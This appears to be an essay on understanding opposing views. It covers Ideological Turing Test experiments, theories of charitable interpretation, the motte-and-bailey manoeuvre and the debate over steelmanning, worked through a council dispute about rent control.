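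Researchers had tried something similar long before Caplan named the test. *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes a 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, who recruited student supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War. Each student wrote statements that a typical "hawk" and a typical "dove" on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements meant to represent their own side, and both groups rejected more of those written by opponents than of those written by allies.

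*Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports more recent and more encouraging results. Researchers randomly assigned members of both parties to write 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". People from both parties then tried to tell the sincere writers from the pretenders. Members of each party imitated the other convincingly.

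### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

For *The Ideological Turing Test*, the most detailed of these studies, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people online, 100 from each side of three disputes in Britain: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Participants imagined chatting with one person from each side of their dispute and wrote three reasons each might give. This produced 1,200 reasons on each topic, half of them sincere and half imitations.

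Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons on a scale of 1 to 7. Each person rated 60 reasons without knowing who had written them, and each reason was rated by ten people from each side.

Brand and colleagues scored the imitations by two criteria. An imitation met the absolute criterion if someone who held the view rated it "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative criterion if it scored at least as high as the average that holders gave one another's reasons, rounded to the nearest whole point.

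| Writers | Posing as | Average for sincere reasons | Average for imitations | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.5 | 4.5 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.0 | 5.8 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.6 | 5.0 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 6.0 | 5.2 | 54% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 5.1 | 4.9 | 46% | 64% |
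| Remain voters | Leave voters | 5.2 | 5.0 | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' results show why the criterion matters. Non-vegans were lukewarm about all the arguments, and even agreed very slightly more with the case for veganism than with the case against it. They rated their own side's reasons 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass the relative test without persuading anyone to agree with it. Vegans agreed strongly with one another, so non-vegans who imitated them needed a 6. The two groups had the same relative pass rate even though non-vegans had to meet a higher standard.

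For the same reason, the figures of 71% for veganism, about 65% for Brexit and 54% for vaccines cannot be used to rank the topics by how well opponents understand each other. The passing threshold for Brexit was only 5, or "somewhat agree". These are also percentages of reasons rather than people, so they do not mean that 71% of vegans passed.

Brand and colleagues conclude that mutual understanding was high, but they acknowledge that the pass rates could be read as surprisingly good or surprisingly poor. Knowing how often sincere reasons met the same standard would help. Imitations passed 54% of the time, which would be nearly as good as sincere reasons if those passed 60% of the time, but much worse if they passed 90% of the time. The average scores suggest that imitations came fairly close, although they scored lower on every topic, much as they did in 1972. The gap was widest for vaccines.

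After allowing for differences between writers, raters and reasons, Brand and colleagues found no evidence that either side of a dispute was better at the relative test. Neither this study nor the one on Democrats and Republicans supports Krugman's claim that one side understands the other much better than it is understood in return.

### Who passes, and what passing shows

The results did not support Brand and colleagues' prediction that people who often read about a topic, or discussed it with opponents, would be better at imitating them. On veganism, people who reported more reading and discussion were less likely to meet the absolute criterion. This may be partly because vegans talk about veganism more than other people do and had the harder task of winning agreement from lukewarm non-vegans. Self-reports of these habits are also imprecise, and an hour of "discussion" can consist of repeating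 one's own case.

Writers who passed judged their opponents less harshly on Brexit and veganism, the only two topics for which the researchers measured this, but the size of the difference varied greatly. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute test rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures for veganism were 58% and 56%.

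The large difference on veganism is probably due in large part to who passed. Non-vegans met the absolute criterion more than twice as often as vegans, so comparing those who passed with those who failed largely means comparing non-vegans with vegans. Many vegans object to eating animals on moral grounds, which gives them an obvious reason to judge the other side's morals more severely. Even the smaller links do not show that understanding opponents makes people kinder, because people who already think well of their opponents may try harder to represent them.

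Someone can imitate people very well and still despise them. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* gives the example of Ron Stallworth, the black detective who infiltrated the Ku Klux Klan. He had to understand how Klansmen thought, but he did not have to find any merit in their views.

The researchers also made the imitations more convincing by removing the sarcastic or insulting remarks that many writers had added about their opponents before anyone rated the reasons. One participant had described vaccine opponents as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, and the edited version stated only the expectation, in the first person. The editing kept insults from distorting the ratings, but a real opponent reading the original would have known at once that the writer was an outsider.

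Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for reasons that people would give rather than good reasons, so the test measures knowledge of the common version of a view. Listing three short reasons is also much easier than explaining how someone sees the world. A vaccine supporter can write "I don't trust the government" and win agreement without knowing what caused the distrust or what might reduce it.

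A harder test would ask the imitator about an unrehearsed case, such as whether the parent would accept the vaccine if a foreign regulator had approved it, or if the same developers had taken five years longer. A doctor who knows only that the parent thinks the vaccine was "rushed" may expect the extra years to be enough, but one who understands the complaint that officials don't look for harms would expect the parent to ask who had been looking during those years. The doctor can then check the prediction by asking the parent.

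## Choosing a reading of an unclear argument

At a council meeting about extending rent control, a tenant stands up and says, "Rent control protects people, and economists ignore that." That sentence could express several arguments, and a councillor who wants to answer him needs to decide which one he is making before she looks up evidence.

Govier's *A New Approach to Charity* lists six decisions an interpreter faces: whether the passage contains an argument, which sentences are premises and conclusions, what the unclear words mean and whether the writer meant them literally, what standard of inference to apply, whether anything is missing, and what the missing part is. These decisions suggest a procedure that an interpreter can follow on paper.

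1. Copy down what the arguer said, in his own words.
2. Mark the words and quantities that could mean more than one thing.
3. Write out any premise he would need to reach his conclusion.
4. Build two or three complete arguments and compare them with his wording and the context.
5. Ask him, where possible, which of them is his.

### One sentence about rent control

If the councillor copies the tenant's words, she won't replace "protects people" with "keeps rents down", which he did not say. She will also see that he stated no conclusion. He probably wants the council to extend rent control, but he may only be complaining about an economist who spoke before him.

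Nearly every expression in the sentence has at least two meanings:

| Expression | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rent control | The city's present law, with its exemptions | Any limit on rents, including a stricter one |
| Protects | Lets tenants stay in their homes | Keeps housing affordable |
| People | Tenants now living in the covered buildings | Everyone who rents in the city, now or later |
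| Economists | Those who have advised the council | The whole profession |
| Ignore | Never study | Study, but give too little weight |

These five expressions already allow 32 combinations, although most are unlikely. An interpreter can also leave some phrases out. Govier discusses an article against cat licences that includes the line "You can no more license cats than you can license the wind." She treats the line as a joke because it would be a feeble analogy if meant seriously, and because the article's argument is clear without it.

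The tenant's missing premise has to connect protecting people with what the council should do. "A city should adopt any policy that protects people" would connect them, but it is false, since a permanent curfew might protect people. "Protecting present tenants justifies some harm to later ones" is more plausible, but the tenant may not accept that there is any harm. Douglas Walton and Chris Reed, whom Lewiński cites, warn that supplying premises charitably can produce a kind of straw man, because the interpreter attributes to the arguer something he never endorsed. The councillor can put her additions in brackets so that she does not later quote them as the tenant's.

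Asking the arguer usually helps, but the way the councillor asks can change the answer. Lewiński imagines someone whose vague argument is under attack until a bystander offers a better version. The arguer replies, "Yes, this is what I was trying to say." He may have meant it all along or only just adopted it, and nobody else can tell which. The councillor should begin with an open question, such as "Who does it protect, and from what?", and offer her own version only afterwards. If the tenant accepts that version, she can fairly expect him to defend it, even if he originally meant something else.

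### What makes a reading the strongest

To follow Scriven's advice to make the best of an argument, an interpreter must be able to tell which reading is best. Lewiński shows why this is difficult with the example "Don't trust him, he's a liar," where the reading that makes the premise easiest to defend makes the argument as a whole weaker. If "liar" means someone who has lied at least once, the premise is very easy to defend, but it is a poor reason for distrust because nearly everyone has lied and we trust many of them. If "liar" means a habitual liar, the premise would be a good reason for distrust, but the arguer needs much more evidence for it.

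The same thing happens with "Rent control protects people." If the tenant means that it protects at least one person, he is certainly right, but almost any policy does that. If he means that it protects everyone who rents, his premise would strongly support extending the law, but it is hard to defend. If he means that it protects most tenants in the covered buildings, his premise would give the council a real reason to extend the law and might also be true.

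"Strongest" can also mean "boldest". One example is the remark "I wouldn't go out with him, because mathematicians are so boring." Adler's version of charity favours reading it as a claim about all mathematicians, because a bolder claim faces a more severe test. Francisca Snoeck Henkemans favours the reading that the arguer is most likely to defend successfully, here "some mathematicians". Lewiński agrees with her, since the modest claim survives more criticism. But his own example of the liar counts against this choice. The claim that some mathematicians are boring gives the speaker little reason to turn this one down, and "most mathematicians" would give a better one.

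The most defensible reading is also not always the most natural one. If a student says that "some of us" got into a sold-out concert, listeners will assume that at least three did, although a logician would accept the claim even if only one did. Lewiński sees no reason why a friend who disputes the student's account should have to adopt the logician's reading.

Govier leaves open whether to prefer a reading of an argument with doubtful premises and good reasoning or one with acceptable premises and poor reasoning. The example of the liar suggests preferring good reasoning. People usually offer a premise because they think it supports their conclusion, so an interpreter should first look for a meaning of the premise that would support the conclusion if true. She can then check whether the premise is true in that sense.

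### How much an interpreter may add

Scriven allowed critics to reword a passage slightly so that it says what "a sensible person" would more likely have meant. A councillor who followed him might reword the argument as "Rent control protects many present tenants, and some economists give this too little weight." Each change is small, but together they turn a sweeping accusation into a moderate remark that few people would dispute.

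Johnson called this kind of repair welfare. He accepted that arguers deserve the benefit of the doubt, but only if they are serious, the matter is serious, and they have fully expressed their argument. The tenant and his subject are serious, but he left out his conclusion and at least one premise, so under Johnson's rule he would not get the benefit of the doubt. That seems too strict, because incomplete arguments need interpreting the most.

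Govier's moderate charity lies between these positions. It requires more than what she calls truistic charity, which is careful reading with attention to irony and context. But unlike strong charity, it lets the reader accept a worse argument when the evidence points to one. Govier illustrates this with a dispute in which the president of Atomic Energy of Canada said that his company could dispose of radioactive waste safely in deep vaults. "Safely" might mean with no risk at all or with a small, acceptable risk. The second meaning makes his claim more plausible, and nothing he said excluded it, so she adopts it.

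Govier does not do the same for William Gold, the columnist who wrote that nuclear weapons would not disappear. Gold introduced the claim with the words "Two things are certain". An interpreter who softened it to a guess about the next few years would contradict him, so she leaves the premise as he stated it, even though it is a bad one.

By this standard, the councillor may take "ignore" to mean "give too little weight", since people often use the word that way, and "economists" to mean "many economists". But if the tenant had said that no economist had ever looked at the question, she would have to treat that as his claim and tell him it was false.

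Govier acknowledges that the evidence seldom supports two readings exactly equally, so her principle is most useful for choosing between readings that are about equally likely. Stevens doubts that debating how much charity to apply can solve the problem, because even a small change can lead an interpreter away from the reason the arguer meant to give.

### Whose reasons the reading should capture

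Suppose the councillor once studied economics. She knows that people with friends, jobs and schools nearby have a lot to lose if their rent rises, and that nobody sells insurance against this. She takes the tenant to mean that rent control provides that insurance, and she replies that the council could provide it more cheaply by paying tenants whose rents jump. But the tenant was thinking of neighbours whose landlord evicted them to sell their flats, and her payments would not have kept them in their homes.

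This is what Stevens means by saying that egocentric charity distorts an argument. The councillor has picked a reason that she already accepted and that the tenant's words could express. The council learns from him only what she could have told it herself, and he does not find out whether his own argument has a fault. He may also find it awkward to correct her, since she was trying to be generous. Stevens thinks this makes a charitable distortion harder to resist than a hostile one.

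With emic charity, the councillor would first find out how tenants who support rent control see the matter. Preston and Singh (2018) give one account in *Rent Control Works*, written for Tenants Together, a Californian renters' organisation. They consider evictions for profit an abuse that lawmakers could stop, and blame them on loopholes in rent control laws, not on rent control itself. They criticise economists who accept that housing is a "mere commodity", and want researchers to give more weight to the stability of tenants and communities. Seen this way, the tenant's complaint makes sense even if economists have measured how many people rent control helps, because he may object to how little the result affects their conclusions.

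If the councillor now told the tenant that she understands why he feels as he does and moved on to the next item, he would have good reason to feel brushed off. Stevens uses an example originally from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain what is wrong with using emic charity alone. A walker in the desert has angered a poisonous snake and believes that she must run to save her life. Her belief gives her a subjective reason to run, but she has an objective reason to stand still because this snake attacks moving targets.

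Emic charity means looking only for a speaker's subjective reasons. If the walker shouts "Run!", her companion needs to consider whether running will save them, as well as why she thinks it will. Similarly, a councillor who works out only why rent control appeals to the tenant has treated him as an object of study, without considering whether he might be right.

Stevens therefore recommends using both kinds of charity in sequence. While the councillor learns how the tenant sees things, she looks for points on which they agree. She may agree, for example, that a forced move harms a family by far more than the difference in rent. She can then read him as arguing that rent control prevents forced moves, and that judging it only by rents and supply leaves out most of the benefit. This reading is faithful to him, and she can take it seriously.

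Next she tries to treat this as a reason for extending the law, but finds a difficulty. A limit on rent gives the landlord a motive to remove the tenant and sell the flat. The argument would work better with the premise that the council will also restrict evictions and sales, but the tenant has not mentioned this. If she had begun with her own assumptions, she might have added the premise without noticing. Because she knows what he meant, she can see that the premise is hers and raise the difficulty as an objection: "What would stop your landlord from selling?" He may have a good answer. An interpreter can also begin with her own best reading and let the arguer correct it, or alternate between the two kinds of charity.

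The sequence fails when the two people's outlooks have too little in common. Stevens suggests that the interpreter may then do better to look for any reason to respect the other person's view, even if that reason is the interpreter's own, or to break off. Following the sequence can also be unwise when the other person's outlook is harmful or humiliating, although Stevens thinks that an interpreter who rightly holds back still has some reason to regret it.

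Another difficulty is that the councillor decides which parts of the tenant's outlook overlap with her own. If he believes that nobody should profit from owning someone else's home, and she holds no similar belief, she may record an objection when the idea is only unfamiliar to her.

### Making a strange view familiar

Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, accuses historians of philosophy of concluding that, when a philosopher they admire wrote something they consider absurd, he must have meant something more sensible. In 1984 Jonathan Bennett thought that tropes (particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple) were nonsense, and he argued against finding them in Spinoza. By 2001 he had come to accept tropes and read Spinoza as believing in them. Melamed asks why Bennett's change of mind should have any bearing on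 what Spinoza wrote in 1677.

Melamed finds the same habit in political history. Jonathan Israel traces modern values such as toleration, democracy and sexual equality to Spinoza and his followers. Melamed replies that Spinoza wanted the state to control religion, considered women inferior to men, and thought that ordinary people mainly needed to learn obedience. Readers who turn Spinoza into a modern liberal miss a well-argued challenge to their own beliefs, which Melamed considers the best reason to read him.

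Melamed would allow charity perhaps only when an author contradicts himself within a single text. Even then, the interpreter should first consider whether the author did it deliberately, changed his mind while writing, or had not decided. This rule suits a philosopher who left hundreds of pages of evidence, but it would not help the councillor, who has only one spoken sentence to interpret and must fill in what it leaves out.

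She can still use the story about Bennett to check her reading, by asking whether she would choose it if she held the opposite opinion of rent control. Translating the tenant's belief about profit into a point about missing insurance would probably fail this check, because it appeals to her mainly as someone trained in economics. She should write the belief down as he holds it, even if she then rejects it.

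### What rent control did in San Francisco

Once the councillor has a faithful reading, she can separate the empirical claims from the value judgements, which evidence alone cannot settle. The effects of rent control on current tenants, the supply of rented housing and rents across a city are empirical questions, while how much current tenants' security matters compared with the disadvantage to people who arrive later is a question of value.

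Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, studied a change in San Francisco's rent control law. The city had limited rent increases since 1979 but exempted owner-occupied buildings with four or fewer flats. In 1994 voters narrowly removed the exemption for buildings constructed before 1980. The economists compared tenants of these older small buildings, who gained protection, with tenants of small buildings from the 1980s, who did not, adjusting for neighbourhood and how long each person had lived there.

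From 2000 to 2004, about 18% of tenants without rent control still lived at their old address, and rent control raised that to about 22%. It also raised the share still living in San Francisco from about 51% to 56%. The effect was generally stronger among older tenants and those who had already lived in their homes for several years. But older tenants who had moved in recently, in areas where house prices rose fastest, were less likely to stay than similar tenants without rent control. Diamond and colleagues suspect that landlords there, who had the most to gain, worked hard to remove them.

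Landlords also converted flats for sale or redeveloped their buildings. As a result, about 15% fewer renters lived in the newly covered buildings than the economists would have expected from the other buildings.

The evidence on city-wide rents is less direct. In this article, Diamond and colleagues inferred that these rents "likely" rose because fewer homes remained to rent, but they did not measure the law's effect on them. Preston and Singh, answering a 2017 draft that put the increase at 7%, object that the city lost only a tiny fraction of its rented housing. However, small buildings held about 44% of that housing in 1990, so a 15% loss in most of them could amount to 6% of the total. Some people who bought the converted flats would otherwise have rented, which would reduce the effect on rents. Preston and Singh also blame the technology boom and short-term holiday lets for high rents.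 They may be right, but a smaller supply could still have added to the increase.

So the first half of the tenant's sentence is largely true of San Francisco if "people" means the tenants whom the law newly covered in 1994, but probably false if it means everyone who rents there. This evidence also concerns a law that allowed conversions and let landlords raise the rent freely between tenancies, so it does not show what the stricter law that Preston and Singh want would do.

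The second half of the sentence is a factual claim or a value claim depending on what "ignore" means. If economists ignore a benefit only when they never study it, Diamond and colleagues' study is a counterexample, and Preston and Singh themselves quote the draft's findings as proof that rent control works. If the tenant means that economists give the benefit too little weight, he disagrees with them about values. Diamond and colleagues describe the law as a transfer from future renters to the renters of 1994, and they conclude that the lost supply undermined its goals. That conclusion depends on what the goals were, because if voters wanted to keep existing tenants in the city, the law partly succeeded.

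Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about the law. One might support it because losing a home is worse than paying more for a new one. The other might oppose it because, as Diamond and colleagues point out, future renters bear the cost but have no vote.

### Retreating to a safer claim

Suppose the tenant says that rent control keeps the whole city affordable. When the councillor mentions the lost housing, the tenant answers, "I'm only saying that it stops people losing their homes." A week later he hands out leaflets that promise affordable rents for everyone.

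The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was the pleasant land where people wanted to live, and the motte was a fortified mound where they retreated when attacked. Similarly, an arguer can make a bold claim, retreat to one that is easier to defend when challenged, and return to the bold claim once the critic has gone.

Alexander, who helped popularise the term, illustrates it in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) with the sentence "reality is socially constructed". The safe claim is that people see the world through categories they learn from their society, so one person may call a bluish-green shade blue and another green. The bold claim is that no society's account of nature is truer than any other's.

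Opponents of rent control can do the same. One might claim that economists have proved rent control raises everybody's rent and, when challenged, say only that landlords in San Francisco rented out fewer flats.

A single retreat does not establish the pattern, since the arguer may be clarifying what he meant or honestly conceding a point. Two members of a campaign may also hold different views, so that neither has retreated. The councillor can ask the tenant whether he would be satisfied if she accepted only the safe claim. She can also check whether his proposal depends on the bold claim. If he only wants to help present tenants stay, the safe claim may be enough. If he wants the council to rely on rent control instead of building homes, he needs the bold claim and has to defend it.

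They should settle the wording before either brings in evidence. A usable version specifies the law, the people, the outcome, the period and the comparison. They might agree on this: "If the council extends the present law to small buildings, more of their current tenants will still live in the city in ten years than if it does not." She should then ask whether he also claims that rents elsewhere will not rise, and write down his answer separately.

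He should be free to narrow the claim after he hears the evidence, but they should record the change so that both know he has given up the earlier version. If the councillor instead reinterprets his words in his favour each time he meets an objection, he never has to admit that he has changed the claim, and he can put the bold version back on the leaflet.

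## Improving an opponent's argument: uses and dangers of steelmanning

The councillor now understands the tenant's argument about forced moves and objects that landlords may remove tenants and sell. She has finished interpreting the argument, but if she also wants to know whether the council should extend the law, and not only whether the tenant has given a good reason to, she can try to repair the argument herself.

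She could, for instance, consider a law that limits rents, restricts the conversion of rented flats for sale, and exempts new buildings so that developers keep building. The case for this law is a steelman because the tenant never made that case and it answers the main objection. The law may still fail, for example if owners leave flats empty or stop repairing them, but she would have had no reason to look into that if she had considered only the tenant's version.

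She has also changed his conclusion. He wanted the council to extend the present law, and she is now defending a different law. Writers on steelmanning disagree about whether such changes help a discussion or derail it.

### Bensinger's case against steelmanning people

Rob Bensinger, a writer on LessWrong, calls steelmanning "a useful niche skill" in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He recommends it for brainstorming but not as a standard part of arguing. He would rather people learn about the subject itself, pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests, and look for cruxes. Bensinger uses "passing" to mean describing a person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not imitating their vocabulary. A crux is a point that would change someone's mind. For the tenant, it might be whether landlords would sell their flats anyway.

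His main argument is that what someone believes is a question of fact. An interpreter who answers it by choosing the belief that reflects best on the other person is treating it as a question of fairness, which makes it harder for her to notice that person's mistakes or understand that person's actions.

Bensinger dislikes the word "charity" even more, because people use it for finding out what someone thinks, for improving their argument and for being friendly to them. Someone who claims to be steelmanning at least admits to changing the argument. He saw one advantage in the vagueness of "charity", since it lets people drop a false view without much embarrassment by saying they meant the charitable version all along, but he decided that this did not make up for the confusion.

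He quotes two people who disliked having others steelman them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resembled his views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, argued that if someone might have a good argument, the interpreter should find out what it is, since the interpreter's own version will usually be weaker. He added that if the person has no good argument, it is false to pretend otherwise, and that an interpreter who wants to look for better arguments in case they exist can do so without involving that person.

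Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. Someone who knows quantum mechanics only from Deepak Chopra, a writer on alternative medicine, should try to imagine what an intelligent person might mean by it before dismissing the theory. A speaker may also offer a steelman to show her own assumptions, provided she presents them as hers.

### Davis's reply

In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis argues, against Bensinger, that steelmanning is the tool for ordinary use and ITT-passing the one for special cases. He imagines a conversation between two people who care only about finding the truth. If one makes a flawed criticism, the other should repair it and see whether the repaired version exposes a weakness in his own idea, because he would learn nothing from rebutting the flawed one. Each should be just as glad to have his own criticisms repaired.

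Davis has less use for the Ideological Turing Test. He admits that he could not pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, but he accepts this because he already has strong reasons to doubt both and his time is limited. He does not want critics to have to pass a test on his beliefs before they speak, since that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes. He regards needing the test as a sign that a conversation has gone wrong, and would ask for something like it if someone kept misrepresenting him or claimed to be steelmanning but kept producing arguments worse than the originals.

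He compares improving an argument to writing software. When a colleague suggests a change to his code, he often accepts it with edits of his own, and the code gets better because each of them knows things the other does not. He uses this comparison to answer Yudkowsky's advice to look for better arguments on one's own.

However, programmers can run the code to see whether it works, while the councillor and the tenant have no comparable test. She thought her first idea, that rent control works as insurance, improved his argument, but he would have thought it made the argument worse. When people disagree about what makes an argument good, someone who repairs another person's argument without asking imposes her own standards on it. Davis's advice therefore works best where both sides accept the same test, as they might for a proof or a forecast for a specific date.

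In a later comment on his own post, Davis complained that LessWrong had reversed its position. In 2008 Kaas advised anyone interested in truth to fix their opponents' arguments, but in 2017 Yudkowsky said that he and Karnofsky were both on record against steelmanning people. The reversal is smaller than Davis suggests, because Yudkowsky still allowed readers to build the best case for any position but objected to presenting that case to someone as what that person believes.

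Another commenter on Davis's post similarly proposed using steelmanning for positions and the Ideological Turing Test for people. To decide whether a claim is true, we need the strongest arguments for and against it, whoever thought of them. Persuading or negotiating with someone requires knowing how that person sees the matter.

This seems right, and it resolves most of the dispute. The councillor needs a steelman to decide how to vote, and she needs the tenant's own account to answer him. But the first task depends on the second, because people can build arguments only from what they know. A doctor who has never heard of the withdrawn drug cannot include it in a steelman of the parent's case. Someone who wants to improve an unfamiliar view should usually begin by learning why people hold it.

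### The Roman who improved a case for welfare

Someone who skips this step may fill the argument with her own beliefs without noticing. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of an ancient Roman who travels to the present and reads a progressive's article in favour of higher unemployment benefits. The Roman finds it absurd. He thinks idleness deserves no reward and an upper class ought to rule, so he cannot see why anybody would want equality. Then he remembers learning about steelmanning. He decides that benefits would show the people how powerful America is and please Annona, the goddess who personified the Roman dole, and he wonders why the writer did not say so.

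The Roman is now more open to the policy, but he has learned nothing about the case for equality. If he reads everything this way, he may accept one new proposal after another without questioning his outlook, and he will come to believe that many modern people share that outlook.

Another worry in the post is that the Roman will give his new argument authority that belongs to the old one. He might reason that because so many intelligent people support benefits, the case for them must have some merit. But those people support benefits for the sake of equality, so their agreement is not evidence about Annona, who may, for all the Roman knows, like gold coins and hate digital money.

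One commenter replied that this was not steelmanning, because a steelman has to challenge its builder's own position and the Roman had only confirmed his beliefs again. The author answered that the Roman had opposed higher benefits, so the argument did challenge him. Both have a point, since the argument challenges his opinion of benefits but not his religion or his belief in a ruling class. Someone building a steelman can ask which of her beliefs she would have to give up if it were sound. If she would change only her opinion of the policy, the argument may still be good, but she has probably missed what divides her from her opponents.

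Another commenter thought the exercise might be useful to the Roman. If he worships Annona, he has found a reason that should matter to him, but he has learned nothing about why President Obama might want higher benefits.

The commenters also discuss how Alexander used to respond to arguments for banning things that someone might later regret. He tried to restate these arguments as calculations about overall welfare, and then attacked the calculations. He was right to give up this habit because, as one commenter explains, his opponents were openly arguing from moral rules and had made no such calculations, so his refutation only confused them.

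### When an improved argument misleads an audience

A speaker who presents an improved version of someone's argument as what that person said misleads the audience and can also be unfair to the person's critics. Aikin and Casey describe such a case in *Don't Feed The Trolls*.

In a television interview aired in January 2012, Lesley Stahl questioned Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, about his party's refusal to raise taxes. She pointed out that Ronald Reagan, whom the party claimed to follow, had raised them during a recession. Stahl was right, but Cantor denied it, and his spokesperson interrupted to say she had her facts wrong. A blogger, Jim Hoft, then defended Cantor by writing that the top income tax rate had fallen from 70% to 28% under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty.

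Hoft's claim is much easier to defend than Cantor's, because taxes can fall over a whole presidency even if they rise in some years. But Stahl had asked about the increases. Hoft misrepresented her argument in strengthening Cantor's, because a reader who believes that Cantor was talking about the overall change will think that she missed his point.

Aikin and Casey also invent a conversation about the Westboro Baptist Church, whose members protest at soldiers' funerals with signs that call the deaths God's punishment for tolerating homosexuality. Sally, whose local synagogue the church has picketed, says people should ignore its members. Priscilla asks whether their real point might be that a nation's fate depends on its moral fibre. Her question may be interesting, but it has little to do with the signs or Sally's complaint. Priscilla credits the church with an idea it did not express and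 makes Sally seem too hasty in dismissing the church.

Not all such improvements are harmful. In another of their examples, a student called Alfredo objects to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. He asks how anyone could know what they would want if they knew nothing about themselves. His professor replies that Alfredo is suggesting that our social relations make us who we are. Alfredo probably did not mean that, but he learns how to develop his objection. But when a different student responds to a lecture on Descartes with a long story about cough syrup, the professor should reply briefly and move on.

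Aikin and Casey offer four rough criteria. They consider an iron man a fallacy when it is clear that:

1. the argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful;
2. improving and answering it would take more time than is available, and more important issues are waiting;
3. a response would encourage the speaker, in these circumstances, to produce more bad arguments; or
4. the improved version makes earlier critics look as though they attacked a straw man.

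They describe the first two as matters of mental economy and the last two as matters of how well people argue. It seems odd to call the first two fallacies. A professor who spends ten minutes improving the story about cough syrup wastes the class's time, but he doesn't mislead anyone about who said what. These criteria are more useful as advice about when to stop listening. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) also relates the iron man to the limits of open-mindedness.

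The fourth criterion describes a real misrepresentation, which Hoft could easily have avoided by writing that Cantor was wrong about the increases but that taxes fell overall. That would have made the same point about Reagan while still letting readers know that Stahl was right.

Improving an argument can also be a way to avoid criticizing it. Stevens mentions "lazy charity", in which someone interprets an argument generously to avoid the trouble of objecting to it. The professor might praise Alfredo's point about social relations because he does not want to explain what was wrong with the original argument. Stevens thinks this can express contempt, even though it sounds like praise.

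### Charity to one side at the other's expense

Lewiński argues that the same problem can arise even when an onlooker only has to decide what a vague word means. In his example of the sold-out concert, to show that the weekend wasn't bad, the student mentions that "some of us" got tickets, and a friend demands to know how many did. If only two of them got in, an onlooker's judgement of the exchange depends on how she understands "some".

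| Meaning of "some" | The student's claim | An objection that fewer than three got in |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | True | Attacks a straw man |
| At least three | False | Is fair |

The first reading is charitable to the student and the second to the friend. Both are plausible, so a rule of charity toward people who argue gives the onlooker two incompatible instructions. This is Lewiński's paradox of charity. She cannot resolve it by letting each of them use the word in their own way, because they would then be discussing different claims and she would have no single dispute to judge.

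He resolves the paradox by applying the principle only to people who analyse an argument from outside, not to the arguers, who may choose the easiest objection that the words plausibly allow. An analyst should first look for an unambiguous reading, and then for one that both sides can accept. If the two sides cannot both be consulted, as when one is a long-dead philosopher, she should look for a reading that is charitable to both. She should favour one side only if doubt remains, and the setting determines which.

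In what Lewiński calls constructive settings, such as classrooms and most informal conversations, an interpreter should resolve ambiguities in favour of the person making the claim. In critical settings, such as criminal trials and the blind review of academic papers, she should favour the critic. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a judge who gave him the benefit of the ambiguities in his closing speech would be failing in her job. Lewiński adds that a vague speaker has caused the difficulty himself, perhaps so that he can retreat to a safer claim.

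Lewiński still expects arguers to avoid implausible readings, but Stevens doubts that they can do this without some charity, because people from different backgrounds may disagree about which readings are implausible. The councillor's colleagues might consider her version of the tenant's argument natural, while his neighbours call it a straw man. A contest also encourages people to identify with their conclusions, which makes them more likely to misread the other side. So even Lewiński's minimal duty may take considerable effort.

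Stevens's objection is convincing, but it concerns people who are arguing, and Lewiński's rule is still useful to someone who has to judge between them. They can often avoid choosing a side by saying which objections succeed on each reading. Lewiński finds this approach illuminating but worries that it will produce too many alternative versions of a long discussion. Applying it to one ambiguous word takes only an extra sentence.

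Learning how one person sees the world can create the same imbalance, as Stevens points out. If the councillor considers a dispute between the tenant and his landlord only from the tenant's point of view, the landlord's worries about repair costs may look like excuses. She would have to make the same effort to understand the landlord's view before comparing the two.

### Who has to be charitable

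People in seminars and public debates do not always share the effort of charitable interpretation equally. In *The Charitability Gap*, Lockard (2023) argues that academic philosophers read some people more charitably than others, and that they demand charity disproportionately from philosophers who are already marginalised. She is particularly concerned with demands for charity in reply to criticism of racist or sexist authors and texts.

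For example, a student might say that Kant's remarks about race affect his moral theory, and her professor might tell her to read him more charitably. If the professor knows a passage that supports a better reading, he can quote it, but if he only asks for charity, he leaves her to find the support herself. In an entry for Loyola University Chicago's *Graduate Student Profiles*, Lockard calls this use of charity a "disciplining move", and in her article she says it brings unruly philosophers back into line. The student may start to leave out criticisms she expects her listeners to dismiss, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering.

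Generous readings can also silence minority speakers. According to Stevens, Lockard describes how mainstream interpreters reshape minority speakers' arguments into something more familiar. The majority finds the milder version easier to accept, so it can replace the original and remove its challenge to them. The Roman does much the same when he replaces equality with Annona, except that he has no power over the progressive's reputation.

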